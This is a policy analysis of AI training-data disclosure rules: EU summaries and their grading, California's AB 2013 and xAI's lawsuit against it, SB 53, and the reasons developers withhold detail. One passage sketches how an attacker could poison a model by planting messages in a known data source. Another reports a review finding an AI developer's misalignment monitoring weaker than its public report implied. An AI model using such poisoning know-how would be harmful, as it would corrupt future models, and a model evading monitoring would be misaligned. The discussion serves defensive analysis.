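Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to score summaries before any of the largest developers had published one. They broke the template into 242 checks, which they call metrics. Thirty concern the document as a whole, including whether readers can find it and tell which version it is. The rest concern particular fields. For the provider's contact details, for example, an evaluator checks whether the provider gave any and whether they are more specific than the company's general address.

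Each check tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. The evaluator gives 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies this by a weight from 1 to 25. In a section with only two checks, weighted 25 and 1, a provider that passed only the heavier one would get 96%. Checks that don't apply are left out of the calculation. The percentages become grades, from A+ at 95% or more, through C at 50%, to F below 25%.

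In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They graded five documents from other developers.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
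| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document deserved a poor score as a summary. When asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, the company replied that it follows all laws on personal information. But Microsoft called the document a "data summary", and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether it was meant to meet the EU requirement. Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so Microsoft did not have to publish a summary until August 2027.

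Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) concluded in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies could surely disclose what small teams had disclosed. This argument works for simple fields such as a crawler's name, but it is weaker for the rest because the small teams had less to report. For example, Apertus's developers scored 100% for transparency in the sections on crawling, private data and user data by stating that they had used none.

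### From 39 summaries to 80

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August, five days after it began, AIAL, the same research group, had found 39 and graded 38, and it thought another 20 were missing. The average grade was around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. (The group's published scale has no C-, so the usefulness average is presumably close to its D+.)

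By early December the group's website listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The group had graded 64 of the summaries. Part of the increase comes from summaries published before they were due. Twelve of the 16 ungraded summaries are Microsoft's, and most of those cover models from 2023 to early 2025, for which Microsoft could have waited until August 2027.

Each of the largest developers gets much the same grades for all its summaries. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, including Astra's, got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. All eight of Anthropic's got D+ for usefulness, and seven, including Opus 5's, got C for transparency. Gemini 3 Pro's got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. The grades hardly match the rankings in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where IBM came first and xAI tied for last. The researchers found no summary for four of IBM's Granite models,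 while the summary for xAI's Grok 4.5 got C for both, a higher usefulness grade than any of Anthropic's.

The list of 46 missing summaries is provisional, and the true number could be higher or lower. Fourteen of the entries are Google's, and Google may regard some of those models as covered by a summary for a whole family. Gemini 3.7 Flash is on the list, and so is Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model that the 3.7 Flash card refers readers to. In August the group had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but Moonshot's Kimi models and Alibaba's Qwen models are on neither the list of summaries found nor the list of those missing.

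The first problem AIAL described in August was that the summaries are hard to find. OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the researchers found some other companies' pages only by accident. Earlier in the summer, Maynard had concluded that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published nothing using the template. Either their summaries were not out yet, or Maynard had missed them while collecting such documents.

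Besides the missing domains and Common Crawl releases, the researchers complained that Mistral did not identify its crawler, which leaves site owners unable to block it by name. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this was still the case in December. The group credited Anthropic and Mistral for publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, since such models often differ in important ways.

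The group also objects to vague wording. When Microsoft writes that it "may use" a filter for illegal content, readers can't tell whether it did. OpenAI uses the same construction for Astra. The group's objection to Anthropic's statement that it collected some data up to a given date is weaker, because the template requires only the latest date of collection, which Anthropic provides.

### How much the grades can show

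A provider can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory. They did this to reward providers that volunteer more. In its notes on GPT-5.5, the AI Accountability Lab says OpenAI lost points mainly for giving high-level information where more detail "is encouraged".

The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* (2026) calls the choice subjective. Some of the weights seem inconsistent with the group's findings. Being easy to find has a weight of 1, the lowest possible, although the first fault the group raised in August was that the summaries were hard to find, while giving a contact point other than the general company address has a weight of 5.

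The way points are combined also affects the ranking. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but the published totals don't match such an average. The *Methodology* page describes dividing the points earned by the points available, so sections with more heavily weighted checks count for more. A plain average of the published section scores for usefulness would put Bielik (about 83%) ahead of SmolLM3 (about 70%), reversing their published order.

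In the January study, one researcher scored each summary and a second then checked the score with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but the second researcher had already seen the scores, so this is weaker evidence of reliability than two independent sets of scores would have been. Mozilla funded the study, employs Gahntz, and had earlier helped draft a more demanding template of its own. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet tested the framework with providers, rightsholders or regulators.

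Evaluators assume that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a high score for correctness does not mean that anyone checked the facts. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 93% for correctness in the general section, which includes the size of the training data, although no outsider can verify that figure. If Larkfield, the invented company, had trained on nurses' conversations and falsely ticked "no", it would probably get full marks for the section containing that question, whereas an honest "yes" would expose it to further checks on how well it described the data.

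"Usefulness" in this framework covers only whether people can obtain and understand the information, mainly so that they can exercise legal rights over their work or personal data. Bria AI got an A in January for a model trained only on licensed data, which the template lets a provider describe in a few words. A photographer could not learn from such a description whether Bria had used a particular picture, and a safety auditor would learn even less.

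Safety auditors need facts that the template doesn't request, such as the data mix and what the filters removed. A summary could earn an A+ without including any of them. A summary can also lose points for something that researchers may well prefer. SpeakLeash was marked down for referring readers to its research papers instead of describing its public data sources in the summary, which is inconvenient for an author looking for a quick answer but may suit a researcher. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects more broadly that laws of this kind leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden.

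These weaknesses affect the grades much more than they affect the list of faults, because the faults don't depend on the choice of weights. For example, anyone can open the summaries for Opus 5 and Astra and see that they contain no domain names.

### Replies from developers and the AI Office

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond. The template had been public for six months by then, and four smaller developers had filled it in. The researchers suspect the companies were using the year before enforcement to reveal as little as possible.

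The researchers also asked the four smaller developers to discuss their results, but only the Apertus team had replied when the paper was written. That team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account. Its summary for Apertus v1.5 nevertheless got a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original Apertus summary.

In late August, when the AI Office began sending formal questions to developers, Euractiv asked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI whether they had received any. None replied immediately. Euractiv reported that many developers had so far published only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

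The AI Office has not endorsed the grades or published any of its own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start by discussing problems with a provider in "technical compliance dialogues", and that these may intensify now that it has enforcement powers. If a provider describes kinds of website where the template asks for domain names, the office will therefore probably question it well before imposing a fine.

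## What do US laws, other governments and voluntary standards ask for?

The main American rule on training data is a state law, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the EU's rule on public summaries, it calls for a document separate from the system card. But California has no template, so developers decide how much to include.

### Whom AB 2013 covers and what it lists

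California's AB 2013 applies to any person, company, or state or local agency that builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. It covers free and paid systems available to Californians and released since January 2022. A new version, including a fine-tuned one, counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functions or performance. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, as Popular AI notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A two-person company that fine-tunes an open model for public use may therefore have the same disclosure duty as OpenAI.

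The exemptions are limited to systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national-security systems available only to a federal body.

Every other developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses all of the company's systems together in fewer than 300 words.

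| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
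| Copyright, trademark, patent or public-domain status | Some may be under copyright, some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Partnerships give it access to some data |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy; steps to reduce personal information |
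| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Dates of first use | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

The statute defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer arguably has to describe its test sets too. OpenAI doesn't mention any.

The phrase "high-level summary" was a concession to industry. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. A committee lowered the requirement after opponents objected that the definitions were vague and that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. Later amendments let developers report dataset sizes as ranges and limited the law to generative AI.

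According to the law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), California had not explained how much detail "high-level" requires when the law took effect. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, licensed posts from the nurses' forum WardTalk. Under the first topic, it could name WardTalk and its owner, or it could write "licensed professional content". The law's reference to "sources or owners" favours naming them, but Larkfield could argue that "high-level" allows the more general description.

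### Who can enforce it

AB 2013 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money. They can win only a court order or restitution. An illustrator, for example, would have to show a loss caused by the missing information, not by the training.

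Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. The department does not appear to have brought a case as of late November 2026.

A full answer may be riskier for a developer than a vague one. Shen and colleagues argue that a company could rationally accept the small penalty rather than publish facts that support a copyright or privacy claim. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations.

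### What the companies published

OpenAI and Anthropic had posted statements by mid-January, and Goodwin found that neither identifies a specific dataset. Anthropic's is longer and follows the law's list item by item. Shen and colleagues compared the two statements with Google's and consider Anthropic's the most detailed, but they don't think any of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

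Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI, including advertising, phones, YouTube and Gemini. In it, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses under licences "or pursuant to law", and that some contain personal information. Readers can't tell whether these disclosures apply to Gemini, a phone feature or both. According to Popular AI, xAI also names only broad categories of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

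Smaller companies have not necessarily disclosed more. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which is about as broad as Anthropic's newer system-card wording. But Inflection explains that its proprietary data includes datasets it commissioned and others it made with "synthetic distilled data".

The California statements contain some of the information that the system cards no longer include. OpenAI's statement still mentions partners, users and human trainers, whom the training-data passage of its GPT-6 Astra card omits. Anthropic's statement, as quoted by Johnston in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, mentions public information, third-party sources, labelling services, opted-in users and internally generated data. These are essentially the same five sources that Anthropic's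 older cards listed. Johnston was writing when Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's newest public model, so the company had already shortened the list in its cards.

Each statement covers all of a company's models, so neither shows what data went into a particular model. The statute requires documentation before each new release and refers to the data used to train "the" system, so the more natural reading is that a company must describe each system separately.

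Anthropic's statement also depends on information that the company later removed from its cards. When asked for the collection period, Anthropic wrote that it varies by model for public data and referred readers to each model's card. That answer was adequate while the cards still gave dates for the web data, but Johnston could not find a collection period in the Opus 4.7 card. Anthropic has since given collection dates in its EU summaries, but the California statement, as Johnston quoted it, refers readers to the cards. Of the shorter passage's effects, this is the most likely to put Anthropic in breach of a law.

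Johnston's other criticisms vary in strength. Anthropic gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", but its EU summary for Opus 5 puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion. The older figure is technically correct but suggests a much smaller amount. Johnston also objects that the statement leaves out the printed books Anthropic bought and scanned, and this complaint is supported by the EU summary, which mentions "acquired physical texts". The complaint that Anthropic omits audio is weaker, since Anthropic marks audio as not applicable for Opus 5.

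Johnston's main accusation is that Claude wrote the statement. A detection program classified the whole text as AI-generated, and the file's title still included the word "DRAFT". The missing dates matter more than who wrote the statement, because an AI-written statement can still be accurate.

OpenAI's dates are also hard to reconcile. Its California statement puts the start of data collection at around 2018, about five years later than its EU summary for Astra does, and doesn't explain the difference. The statement refers Californians to OpenAI's system cards for further information, but Astra's card contains less information about training data than the statement does.

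### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company argues that the law violates the US Constitution in three ways: it takes property by forcing out trade secrets, it compels speech, and it is too vague to follow.

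xAI also argues that the statute is vague, pointing out that it defines neither "datasets" nor "data point". According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asks in its complaint whether a developer can list "the Internet" as a source or must name one as specific as the Library of Congress. The question is fair, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements suggest that both companies chose an answer close to "the Internet".

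California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. According to Popular AI, xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That could be true of an unusual source that nobody else had thought of, but it is harder to believe of "public internet data".

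xAI's conduct in Europe also weakens its argument. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company names its crawler and states that it obtained text, images, audio and video from third parties. xAI could respond that complying with one government's demand doesn't give another the right to make the same demand. Still, it has shown that a developer can describe its sources in broad terms and keep the particular datasets private.

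The speech claim depends largely on which test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California argues for a more lenient test for commercial speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argues for the most lenient test, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. That test generally lets a government require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the duty isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

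The brief compares AB 2013 to a rule requiring an ingredient label. For example, parents might want to know whether a chatbot learned from datasets known to contain child abuse material, and artists might want to know whether the developer paid for their work. Shen and colleagues find the comparison less reassuring. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, although the agency had found in random samples in 1994 that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They also note that AB 2013 gives people no way to look up their own work.

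CAIDP, a policy group that supports AB 2013, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that without transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments support the first claim for biological threats. AB 2013 does little to help outsiders check, because OpenAI could answer the law's question about data processing without mentioning dangerous material.

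Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that falls between those the two sides' supporters prefer. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (brief quoted in Moreno (2026), *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). At the hearing on 18 November, appeal judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so Bernal's ruling stood and the duty remained in force.

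The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continues. But California's best defence may weaken the law, because the more firmly the state argues that a general description is enough, the harder it will be to punish a developer for publishing one.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California has another transparency law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers the most powerful models and also took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

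A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the developer's web address and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks.

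None of these items concerns training data. SB 53 mentions the data in its definition of a foundation model, which must, among other criteria, be trained on "a broad data set". The law expressly lets a developer put the transparency report in its system card. A card can therefore satisfy SB 53 without including any information about where the data came from.

SB 53 could still apply to some claims about training data, such as Anthropic's statement that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general might have a case if a developer knew such a claim about its training data was false and the claim made a serious danger look smaller. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, 400 times the likely maximum under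 AB 2013.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow SB 53 closely. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers will have to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the Act does not require developers to disclose the sources or composition of their training data.

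### Congress and the White House

Several federal bills would require more than AB 2013 does, but Congress does not appear to have passed any of them by late 2026. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could presume that the developer had copied the work. An author such as Richard Kadrey could have used such a subpoena to find out whether Meta had used his work, which he could not determine by testing its models. The CLEAR Act would require developers to file a notice with the US Copyright Office before releasing a model, describing the copyrighted works they had used.

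A third proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to publish a Training Data Use Record and a second record of the data their models use when answering questions. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). The paper notes that neither this bill nor the European and British measures it examines would require a developer to measure how much a particular work influenced a model.

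Other federal efforts would remove state rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget package that included a moratorium on state AI laws. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) warned at the time that the moratorium would override California's. The Senate removed it from the package by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singles out laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment, and xAI claims that AB 2013 does this. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts.

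The federal government has begun opposing state AI laws in court. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That law bans a kind of product rather than requiring disclosure, so the case is only a rough guide to how the government might treat AB 2013.

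### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The UK came close to a disclosure law in 2025. The House of Lords voted several times to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI developers would have to reveal the copyrighted works they used in training, and the House of Commons rejected the change each time. The final Act instead obliged the government to report on copyright and AI, including on what developers should disclose. In its March 2026 report, the government dropped its earlier preference for letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out, but it did not create a duty to disclose.

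A narrower rule from Britain's competition regulator requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI search features, and to explain how it does so, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*. This can tell publishers where an answer came from, but not whether Google trained a model on their articles.

China requires disclosure to the state rather than to the public. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must explain the source, size and type of their training data, and their labelling rules, when regulators inspect them. Technical guidance from 2024 tells providers to reject a source if a check finds that more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and to have people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection. Chinese regulators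 can therefore ask for details that American regulators cannot currently demand under AB 2013, but authors and researchers don't see the answers. Many of the checks also serve political censorship, so the system is a poor model for accountability elsewhere.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine, hiring or lending, to be ready to explain the systems' results and give an overview of their training data, as far as technically possible. The duty does not cover a general chatbot merely because it is powerful.

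### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards mostly recommend that developers keep good records, and seldom that they publish them. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, suggests more than 200 actions, and a company can follow them all without showing its records to anyone. One action is to set policies for documenting the origin and history of training data while "balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". Another is to record the sources and types of data behind a pre-trained model, along with possible biases.

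ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has more force because a company can hire an accredited auditor to certify that it complies. Its controls cover how the company acquires data, judges its quality, prepares it and records its provenance. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The auditor checks that the company has suitable processes and follows them, but not that a statement about a particular model's data is true. A company may also exclude a control if it gives a reason. The public normally sees the certificate but not the auditor's findings.

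AI developers publicly answer a questionnaire under the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the framework in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April, including ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its questions cover how a company manages data quality, how it protects copyright and privacy, and whether it provides information about its sources of training data, including who labels the data, "as appropriate". Each company describes its general practices in its own words. Nobody checks the answers, and a company that skips a question faces no penalty.

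Companies' joint commitments focus on the risks of AI and rarely cover training data. At the White House in July 2023, seven developers promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and risks, but not on their training data. The safety commitments that 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 don't cover data sources either. But in April 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others adopted principles on child sexual abuse material with Thorn, a child-protection charity. They promised to source training data responsibly and to remove and report any abuse material they found. A company that broke such a promise could face a complaint for deceiving consumers, but an outsider would first have to discover the breach.

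### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it covers about training data | Who sees it | Detail | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Sources, size, crawling, user data and synthetic data | Public | Official template | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, AB 2013 | Twelve topics | Public | "High-level summary", no template | Probably up to $2,500 per violation |
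| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Public sees safety reports | None on data | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nothing | Public sees safety reports | None on data | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, interim measures | Sources, size, types and labelling rules | Regulators, on inspection | As much as regulators request | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service |
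| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Overview of the data, for high-impact systems | Users and people affected | As far as technically possible | Up to 30 million won for defying a correction order, after a grace period |
| NIST generative AI profile | Origin, history, sources and types | The company itself | Suggested records | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | Certifying auditor | Processes and records | Loss of the certificate |
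| G7 Hiroshima framework | Data quality, sources and labelling | Public | Free-text answers | None |
| Companies' joint commitments | Mainly removal of child abuse material | Public, if the company reports | General promises | None directly |

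## Why do developers withhold detail, and could auditors see it in confidence?

Anthropic has not explained why it shortened its list of data sources, but developers have defended such secrecy in court papers, technical reports and interviews. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it withheld details of the dataset because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that "training data is technology" and that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason than safety. Developers may also withhold detail because they fear lawsuits, have contracts with data sellers or want to avoid the cost of keeping records. These reasons all justify some secrecy, but usually less than developers practise.

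### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that a company keeps from its competitors and that is valuable because they don't have it. xAI makes the fullest case that training data qualifies in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's disclosure law. Bloomberg Government reports that xAI calls its datasets and the ways it uses them "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to PPC Land, xAI also argues that developers spend heavily to find good sources their rivals have overlooked, and that a model trained on such a source will probably have an advantage.

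Developers have a strong argument for withholding the exact proportions of their training data, which are expensive to work out, and the identity of an unusual source, since a rival could buy the same archive.

The trade-secret argument gets weaker as the facts to be disclosed get more general. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company that has invented a better rule for filtering text, which could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. The company could also keep secret how it divides datasets between pre-training and post-training, because AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose this. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency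 Law (AB2013)*, adds that both companies posted their summaries without suing. If California accepts those summaries, xAI will have to explain why its own would reveal more.

PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal accepted in March that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The day after it sued, xAI published a general summary of its data, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

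A developer reveals little to rivals by saying whether it trained on users' conversations. Anthropic already confirms in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5 that it did, so repeating this in the system card would tell rivals nothing new. Rivals might benefit from knowing how many conversations Anthropic kept and how it chose them, but users don't need those details to decide whether to opt out.

Some commercial developers disclose much more than frontier companies do, but the comparison is imperfect. IBM, for example, has less to lose if others copy its training methods. NVIDIA has released much of the training data for its Nemotron models, but it makes most of its money from chips and benefits when other people train models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, so comparing them gives better evidence. OpenAI names some of the models that generated its synthetic data, while Anthropic does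 not. Anthropic's synthetic data may be more distinctive than OpenAI's, but Anthropic would need to make that case.

### Copyright suits

On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers about 500,000 books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, at roughly $3,000 each, according to AI Law Wiki. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and reports that several people have appealed the approval.

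Anthropic could have owed far more, because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed. The theoretical maximum for 500,000 works was $75 billion. A company lawyer who knows that figure will hesitate before approving a list of datasets.

Developers can also argue that voluntary disclosure puts those who are candid at a disadvantage. Writers used Meta's own paper to sue it over Books3, and a competitor that used the same books and kept quiet would have been harder to sue. Even a developer with a good defence has to pay its legal costs. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer equally, but a weaker one against disclosure itself.

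The settlement gives developers little reason to withhold broad categories of training data. Judge William Alsup had earlier held that companies may train on books they bought legally but may not rely on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's legal exposure therefore came from the books' provenance, which the phrase "non-public data from third parties" would not have revealed. Anthropic was also sued even though its system cards did not mention pirate libraries.

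A developer may withhold titles, named datasets and purchase histories because it fears copyright suits. How far that fear justifies withholding them depends on how the developer obtained the material. A developer that licensed its books has a fair interest in avoiding meritless lawsuits, but if it downloaded them from a pirate site, it is hiding the fact their authors most need, and the law gives it no general right to do so.

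### Poisoning and misuse

Security is a better reason to withhold detail than it first appears, because Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 planted documents to poison their models. If an attacker knew that the invented company Larkfield collects posts from WardTalk, an invented nurses' forum, before training each new model, the attacker could plant messages there ahead of the next collection. If Larkfield had also published its rule against posts under 50 words, the attacker could make each message long enough to be included. A precise list of the dangerous documents a developer had removed could also help readers find them.

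These risks mostly concern future models. Nobody can poison a model that has finished training, so naming a source after the developer stops using it gives an attacker little. Publishing the end date of the web data is even safer, because an attacker can no longer post anything in May 2025. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a problem. Hattingh lists the risk of poisoning among the things they could assess if they knew the sources.

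A developer can describe a safety filter without publishing what it caught, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filter for biological threats. Their readers learn how aggressive the filter was without learning anything about making a pathogen. Security therefore justifies withholding the names of small, editable sites, the exact thresholds of some filters, and lists of hazardous material, but not source categories.

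### Sellers' contracts and the cost of records

Larkfield's contract with WardTalk's owner might forbid it from naming the forum. The owner may not want the next buyer to know the price, or may expect the nurses to object. A developer that broke such a contract could be sued and would find it harder to buy data again.

Many sellers, however, don't mind people knowing about their deals. OpenAI has named Shutterstock as a partner, and the discussion site Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total. A confidentiality clause can justify leaving out a price or a particular name, but it would rarely stop a developer from saying that it licenses data, which is nearly all that the EU template requires on licences. Developers also help to write these contracts, so they can ask for an exception that lets them show the terms to an auditor. If the owner's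 real concern is that the nurses whose work it is selling might find out, the clause protects the owner against those nurses.

The amount of work needed to document training data depends heavily on how much detail an auditor wants. The Olmo team had 9.8 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. Checking who owned each one would take more than 80,000 working years at one minute per document, so no developer can document the rights to every page it trains on.

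Source categories, sizes and dates take much less work to disclose because developers need most of this information anyway. They have to specify which datasets the training software reads and how much of each it uses. They also have invoices from contractors and contracts with data sellers. Records of older data may be incomplete, especially if the staff who collected it have left. But Anthropic had already written its five-source list, so shortening it would have saved almost no work.

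### What auditors have seen in confidence

Developers have good reason to keep some details from competitors, but they could still share many of them in confidence, most obviously with regulators. The EU's AI Office can ask for a confidential file covering provenance and filtering. In California, developers may redact trade secrets from the safety reports that SB 53 requires, as Sokhansanj notes, whereas AB 2013 has no such exemption. Hattingh thinks that disclosure to regulators alone could satisfy some of the public interest in training data.

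Private evaluators have also had confidential access, and the best-documented cases involve METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models. Developers worry about leaks, so METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

Seeing even a small amount of unpublished material can change a reviewer's assessment. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the August report. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that the company did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models'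 abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers reached that view by reading one unabridged document, without needing the model's weights or on-site access to the company. Their review shows that a public version can give a more favorable picture than the full one, even when the company allows outsiders to compare them. The review did not cover data sources, so it can't show what an auditor would find in an inventory of training data.

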